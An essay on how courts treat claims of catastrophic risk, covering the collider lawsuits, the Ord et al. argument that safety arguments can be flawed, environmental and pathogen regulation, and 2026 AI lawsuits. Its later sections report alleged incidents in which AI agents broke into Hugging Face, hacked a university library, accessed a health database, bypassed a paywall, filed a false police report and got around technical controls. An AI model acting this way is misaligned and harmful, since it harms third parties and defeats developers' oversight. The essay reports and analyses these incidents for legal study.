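Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US government and CERN in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in March 2008. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor described the three accidents they feared and the opposing safety report, but decided the case without ruling on which was right.

Her ruling turned on whether American support for the collider was a "major Federal action", because NEPA requires an environmental impact statement only for such actions. Judges consider the federal share of the cost and how much control the government has. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and earlier courts had found 10% too little. It had helped with 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets and could attend CERN council meetings but not vote. Sancho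 and Wagner disputed the lack of control at the hearing but gave the judge no substantive written evidence. She held that she had no jurisdiction.

The judge would have had to reach the same result even if the danger had been real and well documented. The plaintiffs had also relied on European policy documents that favour precaution when the science is uncertain, but these were not part of American law. Johnson notes that even if the plaintiffs had won, NEPA would have required only a pause while the government wrote its impact statement.

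The government had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing. According to Tan in a University of Michigan technology-law journal, the government said that Sancho had no injury particular to him, because the accident could affect him only by destroying the whole world. Judge Gillmor did not need to decide this. If courts accepted the argument, defendants would be harder to sue the more people they endangered.

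In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on standing and upheld the dismissal. They issued a short memorandum marked not for publication, so it does not bind later courts. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the judges found that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm", and that the US government was the wrong party to sue because it did not control the collider.

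The same court had allowed farmers to sue without waiting for salt to ruin their crops, because the threat was credible enough to count as an injury. The Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Central Delta Water Agency v. United States*, describes the suit, which concerned a federal plan to send reservoir water away from the river that supplied the farmers' land. Everyone in that case knew that salty water damages crops, whereas the parties in *Sancho* disagreed about whether the collider could make anything harmful. The judges in *Sancho* had to take some view of the physics to find the threat not credible, but they did not explain that view.

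Three physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, had submitted a brief to the trial court. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their second brief on appeal, they submitted it because they believed the plaintiffs had misread the first as supporting them. The physicists also argued that withdrawing the American contribution, a tenth of the funding, would not stop the machine.

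Suing CERN itself was difficult because its treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity in those countries' courts. Johnson thought a court in Illinois could have heard a case, because the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago was due to handle about an eighth of the collider's data. But the plaintiffs would still have had to show that CERN was about to break a legal rule, and no body sets binding safety standards for particle accelerators.

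### What a German complainant had to show

Germany has a vote on CERN's council, so a German citizen living in Zurich asked the German courts to make the government press CERN to keep the collider at energies that older machines had already reached. She said that, in the worst case, the Earth would be destroyed in less than five years.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010. Its decision, BVerfG (2010), begins with principles that favour people who fear a catastrophe. The constitution protects life, and the state must sometimes act against a danger that exists only in theory. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. Harm on an "apocalyptic" scale must be ruled out for practical purposes, judged by the current state of science and technology. If scientists seriously discuss such an outcome, or cannot entirely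 exclude it, the state must take precautions or withdraw from the project.

The judges held that none of this helped the complainant, because the state does not have to disprove every warning. The person who gives the warning must first present a coherent case that a danger exists. That case must address the evidence against it and, in an advanced science, be argued at a professional level. It cannot rely on a general distrust of the laws of physics, on isolated warnings, or on a chain of events invented for this one experiment that nobody can test independently. She had relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

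The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from any of this. The judges distinguished earlier cases about nuclear power stations, in which everyone agreed that radioactive material was deadly and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it. They also held that weighing rival scientific opinions is the government's job, and that courts check only whether it has done so responsibly. Some uncertainty always remains, and everyone in a technological society has to live with it.

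*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), an AFP news report, translates the court's central finding, which was that the plaintiff was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Requiring such an account seems a sensible minimum, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a sufficiently terrible result. But the requirement is hard for outsiders to meet when almost everyone able to argue at a professional level works in the field, and it could exclude a correct warning whose author could not yet work out the details. People who sue over AI today can at least cite many named experts and some published experiments.

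A court in North Rhine-Westphalia later went further than the Constitutional Court. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes the state's justice ministry as saying that a hazard was "impossible" given CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports. By then CERN had stopped relying on the 2003 report's main black-hole argument.

### Judging the assessment instead of the physics

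Johnson proposes that judges who cannot follow the physics examine how reliable the safety assessment is and who made it, instead of trusting the physicists or dismissing the case on some other ground. His method has four parts, and a serious enough weakness found under any of them could justify an injunction.

The judge would begin with the underlying theory. Johnson accepts that scientists' past mistakes are no reason to distrust all of science, so he looks for particular reasons to doubt a theory, such as its being new or changing quickly. His main example is the black-hole argument, which changed repeatedly. He also quotes the physicist Don Lincoln, a defender of the collider, who wrote that "we simply don't know" how gravity works at the smallest scales but that the machine posed "precisely zero risk".

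The judge would then consider ordinary mistakes in the work. The last stage of CERN's argument relied on eight white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. For five of them, the only observations cited came from a single 2007 paper, and the astronomers could hardly have known that anyone would use their data to decide whether the Earth was safe. Even Lincoln's book about the collider gives a conversion of light years into kilometres that is about a million times too small.

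The other two parts concern the scientists, who may overlook a danger because they think alike or because their careers depend on the project. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, so disinterested experts would be hard to find. Johnson thought a disaster was unlikely but plausible enough to deserve a proper hearing. He did not say whether a court should stop the collider.

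In the doctoral thesis *Safeguarding the Far Future* (City, University of London, 2023), Arvidsson turns Johnson's categories into a more general test. The reviewer looks for "deficiency factors", signs that an assessment is not yet as reliable as it should be. These may lie in the people and organisations that made the assessment, or in flawed information and incomplete knowledge. The reviewer does not estimate the probability of disaster or choose between scientific theories. The test is not limited to courts, and an international agency could also use it. A finding that an assessment is unreliable would not automatically ban the activity.

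Judges often do something similar with witnesses, so the proposal would be a smaller change for them than it might seem. But almost all frontier research involves new theories and a small group of experts who know each other, so a court applying the test could reject a harmless experiment as easily as a dangerous one. The history of the black-hole argument can also be interpreted more kindly, as physicists continually looking for weaknesses in their arguments and replacing them with better ones. Arvidsson partly addresses the risk of blocking harmless work by refusing to make a ban automatic. If a court finds an assessment unreliable, the natural remedy is to order a better one from people who did not write the first, and to stop the work in the meantime only if the delay would do little harm.

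### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues expressed the same concern mathematically. When experts report that the probability of a disaster is one in a billion, they mean the probability if their argument is sound. They cannot include the possibility that the argument contains a mistake they have not noticed.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, and we can add their probabilities. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is P(A), the chance that it is sound, multiplied by P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if it is. The same reasoning applies when the argument is flawed. Together these give:

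P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in their reasoning is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then the chance that there is no flaw and a catastrophe happens anyway is 0.999 in a billion, while the chance that there is a flaw and a catastrophe happens is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong.

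Johnson reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> for a black-hole disaster. Even if we put that number into the formula and keep the other two figures, the answer is still one in a million.

The formula does not supply those other figures. There is some evidence about how often arguments are flawed, though none from collider safety. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may well be more careful than the average biomedical author, but probably not a million times more careful. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. The strangelet argument for the Long Island collider had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3%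 chance of at least one mistake.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is much harder to estimate. In the table, the experts' figure is fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One in ten | About one in 10,000 |
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
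| One in a million | About two in a billion |
| One in a billion | One in a billion |

Ord and colleagues think we have very little idea which row applies to the Large Hadron Collider. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall risk of disaster would have to stay below about one in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were as low as one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

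A mistake in an engineer's calculations does not usually bring down the bridge, and a flaw in CERN's report would not make black holes dangerous. To cause harm, they would still have to form, last, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. This suggests a probability of disaster well below 0.15%, but the reasoning relies on the same physics that we are supposing may be wrong, so it cannot settle the matter.

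One objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has suggested how it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They accept that their argument may be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the estimate in the worked example from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

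Experts can reduce the problem by offering several independent arguments. If three arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail only once in a billion cases. The three arguments in the 2008 paper by Giddings and Mangano support each other in this way, though less strongly than in this example because the same two people made them. Ord and colleagues recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally.

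A court could order that kind of review without deciding who is right about black holes. It could not use the formula to work out the risk, because the parties would simply argue about the missing figures. (The American judge Richard Posner tried to weigh the costs and benefits of the Long Island collider in dollars, but he also had to assume a probability first.)

### Remote catastrophe in American environmental review

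Courts have more often considered unlikely disasters when reviewing government agencies' decisions under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversaw the statute, told agencies to carry out a "worst case analysis" when important information was missing and they could not reasonably obtain it. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied this requirement to a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider the loss of a ship's entire cargo of oil.

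The council dropped the rule in 1986 because it thought that worst-case analysis encouraged endless speculation. Agencies still had to consider catastrophes with a low probability, but only if the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence rather than pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989 and held that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis. The newer rule resembles the German court's approach. A low probability does not excuse an agency from studying a disaster, but someone has to explain how the disaster could happen.

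Judges also give agencies a good deal of freedom in deciding what the science shows. When licensing power stations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that permanently stored nuclear waste would never leak, though it acknowledged that this was uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

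That deference does not protect an agency that refuses to examine a risk. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a case about a storage facility for used nuclear fuel on the Californian coast. The commission had declined to consider a terrorist attack, partly because it could not calculate the probability of one. The judges said it could still study how an attack might happen and what damage it would cause. Another appeals court disagreed in 2009, so whether the commission had to study an attack depended on where the project was.

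The Department of Energy later had to consider opponents' fears of terrorism at a laboratory for dangerous pathogens in Livermore, California. It examined a direct attack, theft by an outsider and theft by an employee. ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) reports that the Ninth Circuit found this analysis sufficient, and the laboratory kept its approval.

Agencies have had more freedom since 2025 to decide how they review environmental effects. That year the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, including the passage on low-probability catastrophes, and left agencies to write their own procedures. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail. The statute still covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and a plaintiff could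 argue that these include a well-supported risk of extinction. But 2023 amendments exclude projects with little or no federal funding, so NEPA would not normally apply to a company training an AI model with its own money.

### Pathogen research and mirror bacteria

Regulators of pathogen research have had to act on risk estimates that vary far more than those for AI. In 2011 two teams announced they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In 2014 the US government stopped funding similar work on influenza and two coronaviruses while it assessed the risks.

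That year the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They based this on records of accidental infections in American high-security laboratories. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, accounted for his own laboratory's extra precautions and calculated that an escape from it would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

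Fouchier's figure is the kind that Ord and colleagues warn about. It may be correct if every precaution works as well as he assumes and their failures are independent, but the chance that one of those assumptions is wrong must be far greater than one in 33 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is less vulnerable to this problem because it is based on real accidents, though those happened in laboratories that may have been less careful than Fouchier's.

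The government commissioned a long study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the absolute risk. The comparison was enough to show which experiments deserved the most attention. In 2017 officials allowed funding to resume, with a special review for work likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this type until officials had written a stricter policy. Officials could use these measures because the government paid for much of the research, and they did not have to prove in court that an escape was likely.

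Many of the molecules of life can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same set. Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world.

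They supported this with a technical report of about 300 pages, which examined questions such as whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food it could digest. Nobody can safely test the whole argument, but researchers can check parts of it with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to make them. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. They thought this was at least ten years away, so laboratories could still easily give up the idea.

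## What happens when the AI extinction claim is put to a court?

The claim that AI could kill everyone has reached American courts in a business dispute, the trial of a protester, and lawsuits to stop AI development. By mid-November 2026, none of these courts had ruled on whether the danger is real.

### Stuart Russell's evidence in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Before the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell's evidence.

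Under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, a witness must have relevant expertise, and the opinion must help the jury with a question in the case, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the witness has applied reliably. Whoever calls the witness must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all of these requirements. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. They leave the jury to decide whether the opinion is correct.

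Russell offered four opinions. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on them in *Pretrial Order No. 2* on 25 March 2026.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and will transform society | Irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial | Admitted |
| AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social effects unless people learn more about how it works and how to control it | Irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial | Admitted |
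| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks | Only Russell's word and an anonymous news article support it | Admitted |
| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

OpenAI pointed out that Russell had given no opinion on its safety practices. The judge thought his general evidence could still help the jury decide whether the company had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. She rejected the complaint of prejudice because Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself. She accepted Russell's long experience in the field and the figures he cited for private investment in AI as support for his evidence on incentives.

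The excluded opinion says only that the risks "could become potentially catastrophic". The problem was the support Russell cited for it, which included other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge at a hearing in March that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3% a year for ten years (10% to 26% over the decade, if each year's risk is independent). The lawyer said the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their own families. Musk's lawyers answered that they cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt the probabilities as his own.

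This made the numbers hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements that a party offers as true. An expert may use hearsay in forming an opinion if others in the field would reasonably do the same. But the expert cannot simply repeat it to the jury, because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement. The judge gave Rule 403 as a further reason to exclude the opinion. Under that rule, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

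The judge objected to the opinion as prejudicial "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". She did not hold that extinction is too speculative a subject for any expert. The same order shows that she would tolerate a rough estimate if the witness explained it. Musk's damages expert attributed 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, and OpenAI attacked his method as unreliable. The judge found that he had adequately explained the range, which he based partly on Musk's share of the company's early funding. She was assessing whether his method was sound and did not need to agree with his estimate.

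To be better founded, an opinion on extinction would therefore have to be the witness's own. An expert could break the event into steps, give the evidence for each one, and say which steps nobody has been able to test. An expert who wanted to use a survey would need to know whom the researchers asked, how they worded the questions and how many people did not reply. Examining the defendant's own systems would also help. Testimony that a particular model had escaped its test environment, and that the developer could not say why its safeguards had failed, is much easier to check than a percentage chance of human extinction, which the expert might do best to leave out.

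Even that opinion would have helped Musk little, because his claims did not depend on how likely extinction was. A judge weighing the risk of prejudice against value as proof can easily exclude evidence on a side issue. Russell did testify, but the verdict depended on whether Musk had sued within the time limit, so it did not resolve the question of AI risk.

### Necessity as a defence for protesters

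On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

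The necessity defence could in principle excuse such a protest. California's standard jury instructions require the defendant to prove that several things are more likely than not:

- The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to somebody.
- There was no adequate legal alternative.
- The act did not create a greater danger than the one it was meant to avoid.
- The defendant believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too.
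- The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The judge need not put the defence to the jury at all unless there is enough evidence for each element.

Proportionality would probably be the easiest element for a protester to show, since a locked door is a small harm compared with human extinction. Reasonable belief is harder to show, but the protester would not have to prove that AI will kill everyone. Surveys of researchers and warnings from the companies' own executives could help show that a sensible person might fear it.

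The main obstacle is the element of emergency. Courts usually take this to mean a danger that leaves no time to do anything else, and extinction "within ten years" is probably too distant to qualify. Nobody has identified a day on which locking OpenAI's doors would have prevented a catastrophe, and chaining an office entrance does not stop a model from training in a data centre elsewhere.

The protesters could also have lobbied, sued or demonstrated on the sidewalk. They might argue that these options are too slow, or that judges turn such lawsuits away, but federal courts have been unsympathetic to that argument. *United States v. Schoon* (1991) involved people who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American policy in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit held that necessity can never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law that is not the object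 of their protest, and reasoned that petitioning Congress is always a legal alternative. California state courts do not have to follow that decision. Blocking the company allegedly causing the danger is also more direct than blocking a tax office, though a protester would still have to explain how the blockade would avert the harm.

The district attorney's announcement does not mention necessity, so it does not show whether the judge let Kaufmyn's jury consider that defence. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the notion that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Her statement sounds like a response to a necessity defence, but it does not establish that the jury heard one. The announcement came out before the sentencing, which was set for 22 June 2026, and the sentence could not be established.

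Even an acquittal would say little about extinction. A jury gives no reasons, and it might acquit because it believed the protester was sincere.

### Three attempts to stop development

Plaintiffs in three sets of lawsuits filed in 2026 asked judges to restrict the development of new AI models.

| Who sued | Whom | Main legal basis | Restriction on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, in June, with a further motion in September | OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, public nuisance and other claims | No new models without outside oversight |
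| Eight states, on 14 October | OpenAI | Consumer protection | No self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits, on 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | California's Unfair Competition Law | No models more capable than each company's best current one, and no AI systems that direct AI research on their own |

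Only the nonprofits put the end of humanity at the centre of their case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a ten-count complaint that seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of pursuing "the AI arms race" despite knowing that ChatGPT is dangerous, but most of the alleged harms are ones people have already suffered, including help for school shooters, advice on self-harm, and addiction among children. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026), by Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, describes similar claims by the eight states, which say OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

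These suits therefore make a stronger case for the injury than for the connection between the injury and the remedy. A judge who accepted that ChatGPT had encouraged a teenager to harm himself could order OpenAI to change how it treats teenagers. That finding would much less obviously justify a ban on self-improving models, which addresses a different danger. Florida's motion has the same weakness unless the state can show that outside oversight of new models would prevent the harms in its complaint.

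Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida's motion was still pending in November. OpenAI said after Florida's filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It added that it was willing to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause may help OpenAI argue that an order is unnecessary, but because the pause is voluntary, a judge would presumably want to know what would stop the company from resuming training.

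Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the nonprofits' case and no response filed by any defendant as of 13 November. The answers below are therefore the ones the companies seem likely to give.

### Who may sue in California

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff who calls a practice unlawful can rely on a violation of another law, even one that private citizens cannot sue under. A judge can issue an injunction or make a company return money but cannot award damages, so the law suits plaintiffs who want to stop a practice.

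Since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show an injury and a loss of money or property caused by the challenged practice, so fear of extinction would not be enough. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the threat from each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

This argument has a good chance in a California court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' organisation had spent staff time helping members with an insurer's policy on referrals. The state's Supreme Court held that this could count as a loss, provided the organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and was not just preparing to sue. The companies will probably reply that groups worried about a future catastrophe are spending money because of their own fears. They could also say that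 The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the four groups, has not diverted any resources, because it exists to work on AI risk. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, may find it easier to name work it had to put off. The case could continue even if only one of the four had a sufficient loss.

The nonprofits would be in a weaker position if the companies moved the case to a federal court. The federal standing requirement, on which Sancho and Wagner lost their appeal over the Large Hadron Collider, does not bind state courts. The US Supreme Court also held in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, that an organisation cannot create standing by choosing to spend money opposing something.

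Florida and the eight other states have less to prove, because an attorney general can generally enforce a state's consumer laws without showing that the state has lost anything. Their suits are therefore unlikely to fail for lack of standing.

### Future harm as a public nuisance

In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The usual examples are pollution and blocked roads, but in 2017 a state appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. Other courts have refused to extend nuisance to products, as Oklahoma's Supreme Court did in 2021 in a case about opioid painkillers.

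Matthew Platkin, the former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the nonprofits' complaint, wants to apply public nuisance law to AI. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* quotes him as saying that the companies create a public nuisance "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk". The lead was already on the walls when the paint companies lost, whereas the worst harm from AI has not happened. Judges can stop a nuisance before it begins, but they generally want to see that it is likely.

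Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with past incidents. It lists the July break-in at Hugging Face, an attempt by AI agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. These are allegations, though OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face incident.

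A judge can order a company to stop a wrong that is likely to happen again, and a series of similar incidents is good evidence that it will. The nonprofits do not need to prove that extinction is likely to get an order against unauthorised hacking. But the evidence supports only a limited order. If the harm is that agents break into other people's computers, a judge could require better containment or suspend the tests in which this happens. To justify a freeze on all more capable models, the plaintiffs would have to show that nothing less would work.

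For these incidents, the complaint cites news reports about models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX may reasonably say that another company's failures do not prove anything about them.

Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: developing human-level AI or superintelligence, deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack third parties, deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and self-improvement by AI systems. The hacking claim has the firmest legal basis, because California already prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It is harder to name an existing law that prohibits developing superintelligence.

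Even the hacking claim has a weakness, because California's computer-crime statute applies to people who act knowingly, and a company whose agent breaks out unexpectedly may say it knew nothing. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the nonprofits cite a California law under which a developer cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But barring that defense does not prove that the developer knew what would happen. Knowledge becomes easier to show with each incident, because a developer's claim of surprise becomes less believable.

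If the plaintiffs ask for a preliminary injunction, California judges still let a very serious harm make up for a weaker case, more readily than federal courts have since *Winter*. But the plaintiffs must have some possibility of winning, so they cannot get an injunction on a claim with no legal basis, however large the catastrophe they fear.

California also normally requires whoever obtains a preliminary injunction to provide a financial guarantee, in case the court later decides that the order was wrong. A freeze might cost five of the world's largest AI developers many billions of dollars, which no nonprofit could cover. A nonprofit could therefore get an injunction only if the judge set the guarantee far below the possible loss. States usually do not face this problem, so Florida may be better placed to get a temporary order than the groups whose case is about extinction.

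### Executives' warnings as admissions

The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. This avoids one of the problems with Russell's evidence, because the hearsay rule does not stop a plaintiff from using a company's own statements against it, including those made by people authorized to speak for it, such as its chief executive. A judge alone decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so there would also be no risk of alarming a jury.

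Some of the statements are more useful than others. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He said this before OpenAI was founded that December, so he was not speaking for it, and the second half makes it sound like a joke. Altman is not a defendant in the nonprofits' suit, but Florida has sued him personally and could use his words against him directly.

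Musk likewise compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, years before his companies were building frontier models. His 2023 warning of "civilization destruction" is more recent but no more specific. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that superhuman AI raises "safety concerns" without saying much about how large they are.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. The only percentage in the complaint's opening paragraphs is Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly, which covers much more than extinction. A Google DeepMind paper that the plaintiffs cite refers more directly to extinction, mentioning harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", but only as a possibility.

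Anthropic made a more formal statement on 10 November, two days before the suit, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It said that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The company approved this wording, so it can't be dismissed as a slip in an interview. But companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves if investors later complain that they weren't warned, which gives them a reason to include remote risks. The statement also describes how bad an incident could be, but not how likely it is.

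OpenAI's account of the July break-in is probably more damaging than any of these. Athrappully quotes a post in which the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents can now get around technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The account describes what OpenAI's product did, so it does not depend on a forecast, and the company would find it very hard to take back.

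In general, the warnings are better evidence of what the companies knew than of the danger itself. Knowledge matters in a nuisance case, as it did in the lead paint litigation, and a company that has publicly warned of catastrophe can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen one. But being usable in court does not make an executive's guess about extinction well founded, so the judge could admit Amodei's 25% estimate and still give it almost no weight.

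The companies might also answer that they gave these warnings to encourage regulation and safety research. This defense has some merit, because if courts treated every public warning as a confession, lawyers would tell executives to stop giving them, and the public would know less about the risk. The defense is weaker for a company that warned of a danger and then did little about it.

Former employees' statements are treated differently because they no longer speak for the company. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the complaint quotes David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee, as saying the risks are "much larger" than the meltdown of a single nuclear power station. The nonprofits would probably need him to testify. In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about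 why he had left, because they were hearsay. In the same order, she allowed questions to two former board members about an article they had written in *The Economist*, but excluded a *Wall Street Journal* report that no witness had written. The nonprofits take many executives' statements from news articles, and at trial they would need recordings, original documents or testimony from the speakers.

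### Could a judge write and supervise the order?

An injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know what it forbids, because disobeying one is contempt of court. A ban on models "more capable than the most capable current model" would be hard to apply, because a new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, or no better at anything but much cheaper to run in large numbers. The judge would need a list of tests and a limit for each. Companies can also improve an existing model by giving it better tools, without training a new one. A strict freeze might even block a safer model if that model were also more capable.

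The eight states' proposed order is even harder to apply. It would bar self-improving models "unless" OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, but people disagree about what those values are, and no accepted test shows that a model is aligned with them. In practice, OpenAI would bear the burden of proof and could not meet it with current methods. If that amounts to a ban, the states should have to defend it as a ban. Judges in different states could also give OpenAI different instructions.

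Florida's request for outside oversight is the easiest to supervise. The judge could appoint an independent expert to review OpenAI's test results before each new model and report any disagreement to the court. Judges already use outside monitors for prisons and police departments, though a monitor for AI would need access to valuable secrets and the skill to interpret them. The nonprofits' proposed ban on AI systems that direct AI research might also be workable, since a monitor could check who approves each experiment. The parties could still dispute how much a person must do to count as directing the work.

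California judges can also decline to act under the Unfair Competition Law if acting would involve them in complicated policy or require constant supervision. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a state appeals court refused to decide whether nursing homes had provided enough hours of care, because that was the public health department's job. Setting limits on the most advanced AI is more complicated than counting nursing hours. The nonprofits could reply that the nursing homes had a regulator with the power to enforce care hours, whereas nobody currently has the power to license a frontier model.

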